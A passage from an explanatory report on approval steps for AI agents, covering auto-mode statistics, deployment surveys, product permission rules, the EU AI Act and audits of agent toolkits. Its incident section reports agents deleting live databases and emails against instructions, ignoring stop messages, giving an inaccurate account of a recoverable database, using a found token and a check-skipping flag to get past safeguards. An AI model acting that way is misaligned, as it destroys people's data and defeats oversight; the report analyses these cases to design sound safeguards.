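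The ratios depend on how a company sets up its sandbox. Cursor's figures also vary with setup. Only about 7% of chats using its automated reviewer are interrupted, while Gomes and McPeak report that some large customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Even in a sandbox, an agent can damage any files it is allowed to change.

### Harm and output in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm that occurred under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on two scales. One measured the severity of the harm, where 0 meant a reversible change to the user's own workspace, 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly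 the user had asked for the action.

Harm of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This fits the experiment with paid testers, but it doesn't show that auto mode caused the lower rate. Users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval when more can go wrong. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each tool call when he works on production infrastructure. Anthropic recommends the same precaution. If many people follow it, manual sessions will have more chances for serious harm, however well people review them. Cautious people may also prefer manual approval, which would bias the comparison the other way.

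The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If Anthropic's systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. This could happen if attempts that auto mode blocks still trigger flags, which would add many sessions in which nothing bad happened to the flagged group. Anthropic doesn't report how often it flagged each kind of session, or how many sessions it graded.

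The grading model could have made the same mistakes as the automated reviewer. If it also treated a vague request as permission, it would have recorded the harm as requested by the user and left it out of the 2.4%.

A person also may not have seen the harmful action in every manual session. Part of the gap may come from broad allow rules, which apply in manual mode but not in auto mode. A company could remove these rules without adopting an automated reviewer.

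Anthropic's figure for output has similar problems. Among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, people who used it shipped about 25% more pull requests. Enthusiastic users may have switched first, or people with many routine tasks may have gained most from switching. Pull requests also vary in size, and somebody still has to review them. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Even if auto mode caused the whole increase in pull requests, output grew far less than uninterrupted working time, which suggests that approvals were not the main limit on how much people shipped.

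On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on some plans, while Enterprise customers still had to choose it. Comparing the two groups before and after that date would be a better test because it would reduce self-selection bias. Comparisons between modes will become less useful, because Anthropic asks people with a different default whether they want to switch, and those who remain in manual mode will increasingly be those who said no.

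### What one person can still watch

Watching agents instead of approving their actions works only if someone has time to watch. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August, agents in interactive sessions were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but supervise could spend ten minutes on each hour of agent work. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

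Anthropic uses agents far more than most companies, but others are moving the same way. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) that more than 10% of Codex users ran at least three agents at once at some point each week. They also found that the share of individual users who delegated a task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Interruption rates from early 2026 may be a poor guide to how well people supervise several such tasks at once.

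Waiting for people also slows agents down. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reported that 80% of delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input. If nobody is watching an agent, a log lets someone look for mistakes later, but only 20% of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions. The survey also found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities, which suggests that personal habit often decides how much an agent may do. It recommends that teams agree on permissions together.

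Some teams have kept manual approval for actions that other people will see or that affect live systems. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck that he uses auto mode for all his coding but reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work before they go out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they may not be typical.

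Such a policy could require few prompts. In Anthropic's sample of 998,481 tool calls through its API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so asking about those alone would mean eight prompts per 1,000 calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of all calls, which Anthropic considers an upper limit, but the study doesn't report whether people were involved in the irreversible ones. Involvement appeared less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%).

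The 0.8% figure is a poor guide for the refund agent. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where an agent may read and edit files hundreds of times before it does anything permanent. The refund agent makes only a few tool calls per customer, and one of them sends money and another sends an email, so the same policy would stop a far larger share of its calls.

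## Surveys and product rules: where approval points are placed now

Most of the usage logs come from coding agents, and a refund desk or an insurance office may put its checkpoints elsewhere. Two studies from 2026 cover a wider range of work, and their results seem at first to conflict. In one, most agents run only a few steps before they need a person, while in the other, hardly any automations wait for human approval before they act.

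### Deployed agents that stop within ten steps

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They report that 68% of these agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Prototypes and research systems ran longer.

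The 68% comes from only 60 people's answers to a question about how many steps the agent can carry out "until user input is required". An approval is one kind of user input, but so is a customer's next message in a chat. The survey's definition of a user also included other software, though over 90% of the deployed agents served people. Whether users approve the agent's solutions was a separate question. We can therefore learn from the 68% how long agents run on their own, but very little about how often anyone approves what they do.

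Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of deployed agents depend mainly on human evaluation, but respondents did not have to say which method they relied on most. The 31 respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their agent's output, and about 23 ticked a human method, such as expert review, checking citations by hand or trying to make the agent fail. Expert testing before launch would count, even if nobody looked at the agent's work afterwards.

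The interviews are better evidence about live checks. One team's agent recommends fixes for faults in running systems, and engineers carry them out. Other teams have a model score its confidence in each response, then send experts the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Reviewing a small sample won't stop many of the mistakes in high-scoring responses, but it lets the team estimate how common they are.

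### Why teams limit their agents

Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use workflows with steps they defined in advance. One insurance agent looks up a patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is necessary and then identifies risks, always in that order. Teams told the researchers that they had given up some capability to keep the agent under control, for several reasons:

- They can't test the agent well enough. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, and two described spending months collecting and labelling data for their field.
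- Mistakes become more common as tasks get more complex, especially when the agent has to combine different kinds of data.
- Some mistakes come to light late. A coding team can run its tests within minutes, but an insurance team may learn of an error only when it loses money or a patient's approval is delayed.
- Older company systems have security rules that limit what an agent may touch.

Many of these teams restrict the agent's access so that fewer actions need approval. Six teams allow the agent only to read data. An agent that can write a bug report but cannot change the live system needs no permission prompt, because an engineer decides what to do with the report. Three teams run the agent in an isolated copy of their systems. Another team gives the agent the same access rights as the person using it, but has found that the agent can get around these limits when tools and documents have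 conflicting permissions. For agents that serve outside customers, teams add mandatory approval at critical steps.

For many of these companies, waiting for a person does little harm. In the survey, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer, and some of the interviewed teams process requests in hourly or overnight batches. An agent that takes five minutes is still much faster than a colleague who has other work to do. Reviews take just as much of the reviewer's time, but the delay matters less than it would to a developer watching the screen.

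The study can't show that short runs make agents succeed. Pan and colleagues studied only agents that had reached a pilot or production, so their sample would leave out a team that checked every step and still failed. They found many participants through their own professional networks and at events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas.

The data are also old for this field. Pan and colleagues collected them between April and November 2025, when the interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3. Codex users have since begun to delegate much longer tasks. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates, and the ten-step figure is probably the most outdated. The teams' reasons should stay relevant for longer because insurance errors, for example, would still take as long to discover with a better model.

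### Public automations without an approval step

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, studied 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform where people automate work by connecting apps and language models in a diagram. Each template is a file that lists the steps and the connections between them. They wrote a program that traced the paths from a model's output to any external action within six steps and checked those paths for human approval.

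| Between the model's output and an external action | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Program logic, such as a condition or a format check | 41.8% |
| No check | 26.5% |
| A person's approval | 2.8% |
| No external action found | 22.7% |
| The program could not trace the model's output | 6.2% |

If we leave out the last two rows, people approve an action in 3.9% of the remaining templates. Even that may overstate how much people check, because a template counts as having approval if any one of its paths does, even if another path sends messages without approval.

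The count is strict in other respects. The program counted only explicit approval steps, and a step called "review" didn't qualify because the word might describe the content of the task. A template that saves an email as a draft counts as having no approval step, even though a person has to send the email. The external actions also include writing to databases and file storage, which a user can often undo. For many of these actions, the burden of an approval would outweigh its benefit.

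The templates are shared examples, and the files don't show who uses them or what happens when they run. A company might add an approval before using one, or might copy it unchanged. Only 684 templates, or 11%, had error handling that Tang and colleagues could link to the model's output. People may therefore leave out approvals because they generally publish examples without safeguards, rather than because they judged that nobody needs to check.

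One of the templates shows how selective approval can work. Claude extracts the supplier and the amounts from invoices that people upload to Slack. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with existing records. If the case is still ambiguous, the template messages a person, who marks the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it. Tang and colleagues point out that these checks don't show whether the extracted data match the original invoice. If Claude misread $400 as $40 and nothing else about the invoice looked wrong, the error could enter the records without anyone noticing.

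### Why the two results differ

The shop's refund agent could appear in both sets of figures. It reads a message, looks up the order, calculates a refund, pays it and emails the customer, then waits for the next message. Because it takes five steps before it needs user input, it would be in Pan's 68%. If nobody approved the payment, it would also be among the large majority of Tang's templates that have no human approval.

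Conversely, an agent might read 50 documents on its own and then stop for approval before sending a report. Such an agent would count toward Tang's 2.8% but not Pan's 68%.

Pan and colleagues measured how far an agent goes before it needs input, while Tang and colleagues measured whether a person stands between the model and an action. Tang's measure bears more directly on where approval should sit, but Pan's systems are in real use. The gap between the two percentages doesn't show that companies are more careful than people who publish templates. Neither study shows how often deployed agents wait for approval before taking an irreversible action.

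### Actions that products ask about

Users of a finished product mostly get the checkpoints its maker chose. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* covers what ChatGPT may do in the apps a user connects. An action may need review if it can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo. OpenAI's examples are sending messages, creating, editing or deleting files, changing access or security settings, making purchases and sharing personal information.

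xAI recommends that users of its Bots set explicit boundaries for a similar list, to which it adds changes to production systems and accepting legal terms. Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals* has a simpler rule for the company's agent, Work, which asks before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system.

OpenAI and xAI both list money, messages to other people, deletion and changes to permissions. The first three fit Waghmare and Sufi's account of undoing, because an outsider has received something or the only copy may be gone. Changes to permissions are less obvious. An agent that shares a private folder with the wrong person can stop sharing it a minute later, but the person may already have downloaded the files.

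The companies differ on whether ordinary edits need approval. Mistral's rule requires it for all edits in external systems, xAI lists only deleting and overwriting, and OpenAI offers a setting that allows low-risk actions without approval. If the refund agent added a note to each order, Mistral's rule would require up to 300 extra approvals a day for changes that the shop could reverse in seconds.

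These lists sort actions by type regardless of the amount at stake, so a $4 refund and a $4,000 refund both count as financial transactions. A shop that wants the reviewer to see only the larger one has to write a dollar limit into its own tool.

### Purchases and logins by OpenAI's dots

OpenAI's dots are agents that keep working between chats, each with its own computer. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot can do on its own, and a separate check happens before it acts. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December 2026.

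OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that every purchase a dot makes through ChatGPT Wallet requires a security check. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint (Constantin, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, 2026). The payment network then issues a substitute card number, so neither the dot nor the seller receives the real one.

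This is a permission prompt in favourable conditions. The buyer knows what they wanted, and most people make far fewer purchases in a day than the number of refunds a reviewer handles, so they have less chance to tire. But a fingerprint only shows that the right person approved the purchase, not that they read the total, and in the browser studies an extra click did not seem to make people more careful.

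Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that a dot asks before it uses a saved login, then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. One approval can therefore cover many later visits. Because the user gives it before the dot acts on the site, only other checks can protect against mistakes the dot makes there later.

OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over to agents entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. A cap would then replace the permission prompt. Like the shop's cap, it would have to cover total spending as well as single payments.

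### Who can waive a request

ChatGPT has up to four permission settings for connected apps. It can ask before every action, or it can skip asking for reads, for low-risk actions, or for all actions. Users can't make the last setting their general default, but they may be able to choose it for a single app or account. In each product, users can turn off some approval requests more easily than others.

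| Product | What the user can waive | What the user cannot waive |
|---|---|---|
| Apps connected to ChatGPT | Most requests, on some personal accounts | Requests that need additional safety review; members of company workspaces can't save "Always allow" |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Nothing so far | The check before each purchase |
| Claude for Chrome | Most requests on a site the user trusts | Requests to download a file, enter sensitive information or grant an authorisation |

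The list of protected actions in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, doesn't include sending messages, so a user who always allows actions on a webmail site may be letting Claude send email from it without asking first. Purchases aren't on the list either, though Claude would probably have to ask if it needed to enter card details.

OpenAI's rule for company workspaces guards against the very broad allow rules that appeared in the usage logs. Employees can't give up the company's protection to save a few clicks, but they see more prompts and may start approving them by reflex.

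OpenAI also denies some sensitive actions without asking anyone, and Claude Code's auto mode has a similar category. Automatic denial protects a user who would have approved a dangerous request without reading it, but it blocks a user who has a good reason for the action. It makes the most sense for actions that are very harmful and rarely needed.

Administrators make some of these decisions by leaving a default in place. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, dots became available by default in eligible company, education and healthcare workspaces on 18 November 2026 unless an administrator opted out.

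### When nobody answers

A reviewer may be unavailable when an approval request arrives. At xAI, the request waits for an answer if it comes from a chat the user is taking part in. If the work started without the user, for example on a schedule, the request expires after about ten minutes.

*What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) gives sample code for Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. The program asks for approval up to five times, waiting five seconds each time, then treats silence as a refusal. It also denies the action if the connection to the user fails. A refusal stands for the rest of the user's prompt, so the agent can't keep asking until someone gives in. The code is a developer's example, not a rule Microsoft sets for its products.

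One of the n8n templates instead alerts a manager if nobody answers the approval request in time. A model drafts some content, a person receives it by Slack or email, and the template publishes it if that person approves.

Refusing a request when no one answers in time is the safest choice if waiting does no harm, but 25 seconds is far too short for a shop. Even with a ten-minute limit, nearly every refund request would expire before a reviewer who checked the queue twice a day saw it. The shop could let requests wait overnight and pass them to a second person the next day. It should then check the order again before paying, since the customer may have withdrawn the complaint or received the money another way.

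The order of the steps also matters. If the refund agent emails the customer before it asks for approval to make the payment, and the request then expires, the customer has been promised a refund that was not sent. The agent should send the email only after the payment has gone through.

### Promises to ask and evidence that asking works

Mistral promises that "Nothing important happens in a connected tool without you signing off". If the software works as promised and stops when a person refuses, the user has a chance to prevent every harmful action. Anthropic's paid testers had the same chance, and most of them approved the dangerous command. A company can learn from a product's rules when the agent will ask for approval, but it still has to measure how many wrong actions its own reviewers stop.

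Experiments indirectly support some of the vendors' advice. xAI advises setting explicit boundaries, and Yang and colleagues found that their automated reviewers did much better with stated limits. xAI also suggests telling a Bot to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it asks for approval. This resembles the fuller displays that reduced unsafe approvals in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Those tests used other approval screens and tasks, so the size of the benefit may differ.

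The evidence for time limits is weaker. It seems sensible that silence should not count as consent, but we don't know whether a short deadline makes people answer more carefully or just faster. A countdown could plausibly lead them to click before they have read the request.

### Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act (2024) applies to high-risk AI systems. These include systems used for hiring, credit scoring and education, as well as safety components of some regulated products. The article would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not the refund agent.

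The Act was originally set to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so a company should check the amended text for the date that applies to it.

Under Article 14, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the context and how independently the system works.

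Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. A provider could meet it with permission prompts, or with monitoring and a reliable way to step in, if that is effective for the system. The article's closest thing to a fixed approval rule covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

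The overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone may not be enough. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew the limits of the checks they were given and still missed most of the hidden defects. A provider that only adds a warning about over-reliance would have little evidence that its reviewers will catch more mistakes.

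## Audits and incidents: how approval steps fail

An approval step can fail even when the reviewer judges the request correctly, because software has to carry the decision from the review screen to the payment system or database. If that software fails, a rejected action may still happen, or an approved one may not.

### Approved work that never happens

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested approvals and refusals separately. After an approval, the agent should finish every approved action that is still possible within a set number of turns. After a refusal, the agent should never take the refused action, even if it later reverses it. The researchers gave agents the same task twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked the simulated shop's records to see what had changed, instead of trusting the agent's own account.

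Three models each handled 100 retail tasks that the researchers had chosen as risky. The models obeyed all 300 refusals. Seven of the 300 approvals led to unfinished work, four with GPT-6.1-Sol and three with Claude Haiku 5.5. In most of the seven, the model asked again about something the reviewer had already approved. One of these questions was reasonable, because an exchange had turned out to change the price. The others would only have given the reviewer more requests to answer.

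In 3,300 further runs with approvals, 68 ended with work unfinished, or about 2%. One remedy that Deng and colleagues tried was to keep a list of the work still owed:

*P* = *A* \ *D*

Here *A* is the set of actions the person approved in their latest decision, *D* is the set the shop's records show as done, and *P* is whatever remains. With such a list in the prompt, each of the three models completed all 150 runs on a sample of 30 tasks. GPT-6.1-Sol had completed 142 with the original prompt, but its failures came from a few tasks, so the improvement could be chance.

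The toolkits that run the agents caused more of the lost work than the models did. When an agent in Google's Agent Development Kit proposed two cancellations at once and a person approved both in a single reply, the toolkit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. Both cancellations went through when the person answered the requests separately. Mitchell and colleagues recommended grouping related actions into one review, and builders who follow that advice should test for this fault.

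CrewAI, another toolkit, recorded approvals correctly but did not always return to the approved step after the pause. The fault appeared in workflows with parallel branches or a step that chooses between routes. In tests, 336 of 672 approved actions never happened, while all 672 refusals held. After the researchers repaired the code that tracks waiting steps, all 672 approved actions went through. The 50% failure rate probably reflects the mix of workflow layouts they tested, so it doesn't predict what share of approvals a company would lose. OpenAI's toolkit and LangChain's LangGraph lost no approved work in comparable tests.

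A lost approval can be hard to notice. The refund shop's log would show that a reviewer had approved $40, and nobody would look again until the customer complained. If an employee then paid the refund by hand and the agent later resumed, the customer would be paid twice. Comparing approvals with payments each day would catch this.

### Refusals and withdrawals that stop nothing

Deng and colleagues also ran public templates from n8n, the automation platform that Tang and colleagues surveyed. They selected 100 templates with approval steps they could interpret, and could make a fair comparison in 59. A refusal stopped the action in 55 of these, but the action still went ahead in the other four.

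Three of the four workflows paused for approval, received an answer and continued without checking whether it was yes or no. They then sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production or published a social media post. The fourth workflow followed its separate path for refusals, but a step on that path set the item's status to "Approved". Changing that word to "Pending" fixed it.

All four templates would pass an inspection that only looks for an approval step, so Tang and colleagues' count of such steps doesn't measure how many work. The audit's failure rate was 6.8%, with an interval from about 3% to 16%, but this applies to templates the researchers selected, and companies may repair a template before using it. Any builder can run the same test by refusing a harmless trial request and checking that the agent doesn't carry it out.

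An approval can also become invalid while the action is waiting to run. In tests of the toolkit Agno, a person approved a bank transfer on condition that a minimum balance remained in the account. Another authorised payment then left the balance too low to meet that condition. Agno still made the transfer in all four test cases, with each of the three models. In four other cases, the person sent a new message withdrawing the approval and approving a different transfer. Agno carried out the old transfer before the model had processed the message.

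The refund shop would have this problem if a customer withdrew a complaint while an approved payment was waiting to go out. The shop needs to cancel the stored approval directly, because telling the agent about the change may not stop the payment in time.

### Tying an approval to one exact action

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, designed a way to make approvals binding. They observe that a log entry such as "Alice approved" doesn't identify what Alice saw or which version of the action she approved. In their design, software checks a detailed record of the approval immediately before the action runs. Their own example is a coding agent that wants to add changes to a company's main code. For a refund, the process would go like this:

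1. The program notes which version of the shop's approval policy applies and which earlier decisions are on record. It also checks that every route through the workflow to a payment includes the right kind of approval.
2. It freezes the evidence by saving exactly what the reviewer will see, such as the complaint, the order and any earlier refunds.
3. The reviewer approves, edits or refuses the payment. The program adds the decision to a permanent record, together with a hash of the payment. A hash is a short code calculated from the payment's details, and changing any detail changes the code. If the reviewer edits $80 to $40, the approval covers only the $40 version.
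4. Just before the payment, a small separate program called an adapter checks the record. The agent must have taken a route that included the approval, the decision must belong to the policy noted at the start, and the payment must match the hash. Extra conditions apply if the approval came from a rule or an earlier decision.
5. If every check succeeds, the adapter makes the payment. It alone holds the payment system's password, so the agent has no other route to the money.

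The shop's `pay_refund` tool already does part of this, because it accepts only the number of a stored preview. The full design would also save what the reviewer saw, which would help the shop work out later whether an $80 refund went through because the reviewer was careless or because the request was misleading.

Bindschaedler and colleagues depend heavily on the last step. They point out that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands with access to the user's own passwords, so an agent can act directly without the adapter checking anything.

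The design has not been tried in a live system. The program that checks routes made no mistakes on 999 artificial workflows, and records were reconstructed from 271,035 past reviews of code, translations and writing suggestions. These results suggest the design is feasible, but don't show that it would prevent harm. The design also can't determine whether the reviewer made the right decision.

An adapter would not fix every fault that Deng and colleagues found. It would block the n8n templates that ignored the answer, because it would find no approval on record. It would not recover work that CrewAI had lost, because it blocks unapproved actions but does not start approved ones. It might also let through the transfer that broke the minimum balance, because the transfer itself had not changed. The builder would have to add a fresh balance check.

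### Silence, refusals and retries

Deng and colleagues excluded runs in which a timeout decided the outcome, so their audit doesn't show what these toolkits do when nobody answers. Under the guarded design, silence has the same effect as a refusal because the adapter never pays without a recorded approval, however long the request has waited.

A refusal is hard to enforce because the agent may look for another way to reach the same result. In an example Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent's command to release software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with a setting that skipped the check. When Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks an action, it therefore tells the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. The agent could still disobey that instruction, but it can't work around a refusal if it lacks the necessary password.

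Retries create a different risk, which is paying twice. If the payment company doesn't respond, the adapter has no record of whether the payment went through. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the adapter resend the payment with the same identifying code, so that the payment company can recognise the repeat and pay only once. This works only if the payment company supports such codes.

Their design also lets a company reuse an earlier approval, which works as a strict allow rule. The evidence must match exactly, apart from trivial differences such as formatting, and each reuse creates a new record. In the code reviews they examined, this would have avoided only 0.9% of reviews. A looser rule for translations, which let short, low-risk passages skip review, would have avoided another 8.2% of reviews. But in about 63% of those cases, the original reviewer had made a different decision, usually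 by editing the text. The records made the faulty rule easy to identify, but they would not have stopped the company from adopting it.

### What incident reports can show

Incidents show what happens when real data are at stake. One well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible, and often explain it, but it can't show how often the failure occurs, because nobody counts the agents that had the same access and did no damage. A deleted database also attracts more attention than a month of wrong refunds. People who describe an incident usually have a product, a reputation or a claim for compensation to protect.

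The best-known cases are also a biased sample, because they mostly involve agents that acted without approval. None of the reports on the four public cases described here blames a reviewer for reading a request and wrongly accepting it. This doesn't mean careless approval is rare, since most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command. People may be less willing to publicise an incident when they approved the action that caused it.

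### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing what they want. He had declared a "code and action freeze" and, according to SFist (2025), had told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The agent still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, Fortune (2025) reported.

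The agent could reach the live data while doing development work. The checkpoint existed in Lemkin's instructions, but the software evidently did not enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its tools for restoring data and add a mode in which the agent can only plan.

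The separation was probably the surest remedy, because an agent can't delete live data it can't reach, however it interprets its instructions. An enforced permission prompt might also have worked, since Lemkin would presumably have refused a deletion during a freeze. But he would have had to notice that request among all the others in a coding session.

A stored copy of the data limited the damage. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he later said in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the restoration had worked. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is equally weak evidence of what went wrong. By October, Replit was keeping deleted databases for seven days, according to Palmer (2025).

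### An instruction that disappeared from an inbox task

Summer Yue directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. Her message, which Willison (2026) quotes, ended with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages in bulk. She told it three times from her phone to stop, but it continued, so she ran to the computer.

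Yue had used the same instruction successfully on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which a program replaces the agent's earlier text with a summary to make room for more. She said her instruction was lost in the process. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that she called it a "rookie mistake".

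*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the case with a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent had tools to list, read and delete emails, and was instructed to wait for permission. It deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, the researchers sent messages such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion, and the agent deleted emails in 30% of sessions.

More capable models don't seem to avoid the problem. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested leading agents on long tasks with three rules to follow. On average, about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. A summary tends to keep the goal, which the agent needs to continue, but may drop a restriction that has not yet mattered. In one example from *The Missing Boundary* (2026), the summary kept the goal of repairing a live service but omitted the need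 to wait for the release owner's approval. In that paper's tests, agents crossed such limits in up to 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it kept them.

A builder can therefore reduce the risk by having the program add the user's restrictions back after every compaction. Read-only access to Yue's email would have been even more reliable, since she had asked only for suggestions. If she had later wanted the agent to delete messages, a permission prompt in the email tool would still have appeared after compaction, because the prompt doesn't depend on the agent's memory.

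Her attempts to stop the agent point to a similar weakness. A stop message is also text, so it works only if the program delivers it and the model follows it. A stop button has to end the program itself and be available wherever the user is.

### How far to trust a written instruction

Written instructions do work most of the time. In Deng and colleagues' tests, models obeyed all 300 refusals even though no software blocked the refused actions. They also obeyed another 72 refusals under pressure, for example when the task was urgent or the person had approved a broader request earlier. These refusals were recent and explicit, and the researchers kept the full conversation in the model's context, whereas Yue's instruction was no longer in context.

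One model had no failures in 100 refusals, but its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3.7%. If the refund shop refused five payments a day and relied on the model to comply, nearly 70 of them a year could still go out at that rate. That rate may be acceptable for an instruction about the tone of an email. For payments, a few lines of code that check for an approval would be more reliable and cost almost nothing to run.

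### Amazon's disagreement over Kiro

In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, failed after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises that report and Amazon's reply.

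Amazon blames a person for the event, saying the cause was a "misconfigured role" that could have led to the same problem with any tool. It says the event affected one service, which helps customers track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. It denies the newspaper's claim that a second AWS outage also involved its AI tools.

The two sides disagree more about blame than about how the failure happened. Amazon told the newspaper that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Kiro used the engineer's permissions, so it had the same access. The software therefore had an approval step, but the access settings allowed the agent to bypass it.

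It is less clear whether a second person should have reviewed the change. *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (Hart, 2026) says that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says that peer review became mandatory only after the incidents. Amazon's statement fits The Decoder's account better, since it lists mandatory peer review for production access among the safeguards it added afterwards.

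Narrower permissions look like the most reliable fix here, and Amazon's explanation supports this. Peer review could also help, but only if an agent can't skip it by using an engineer's account. A backup would have helped less, because the harm came from the downtime.

In March 2026, Amazon disputed press reports about outages at its online shop. Ars Technica (2026) carried a Financial Times report of a new rule that senior engineers had to approve changes made with AI help. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had introduced no such rule and that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal page. If that is right, a person already stood between the agent and the action, so asking the same engineer to approve the change would not have helped. A second reviewer would have helped only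 by checking the advice against a better source.

### A password that bypassed the safeguards

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a customer of the cloud company Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it found an access token (a code that works like a password) on the user's computer. It used the token to send a deletion command directly to Railway's programming interface.

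The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway's website delayed the same kind of deletion by 48 hours, during which a user could cancel it, but the programming interface deleted the data at once. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn about this kind of second route, because a safeguard on one route doesn't stop an agent that finds another.

PocketOS's founder put much of the blame on Railway. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports his complaints that the interface required no confirmation, that tokens carried blanket permissions, and that the backups were on the same storage volume as the data. Railway accepts that its tokens were confusing and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but it keeps disaster backups at another site and recovered the data.

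A permission prompt in the coding agent would have been a weak defence because the command identified the storage volume only by a long code, which would not have shown a reviewer that the volume held live customer data. A token limited to the agent's own project might have prevented the deletion, provided the live database was outside that project. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. The delay protects against mistakes by people as well as agents, and it doesn't depend on anyone judging a request correctly in advance. It helps only if someone notices the deletion within two days, which is likely when a company loses its main database.

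Victims do not always recover their data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

### Anthropic's incident log

The public cases involve customers or services that other people use. Anthropic has also described mistakes that its agents made inside the company, including some that its automated reviewer stopped. The remedies in this table are inferences from Anthropic's short descriptions.

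| What the agent did or tried to do | Outcome | Surest remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code server after a vague request | Deletion went ahead | Permission to delete only branches it had created |
| Tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a production database | Anthropic reports only an attempt | No access to the production database |
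| Uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster | Upload went ahead | Keeping the token out of the agent's reach |
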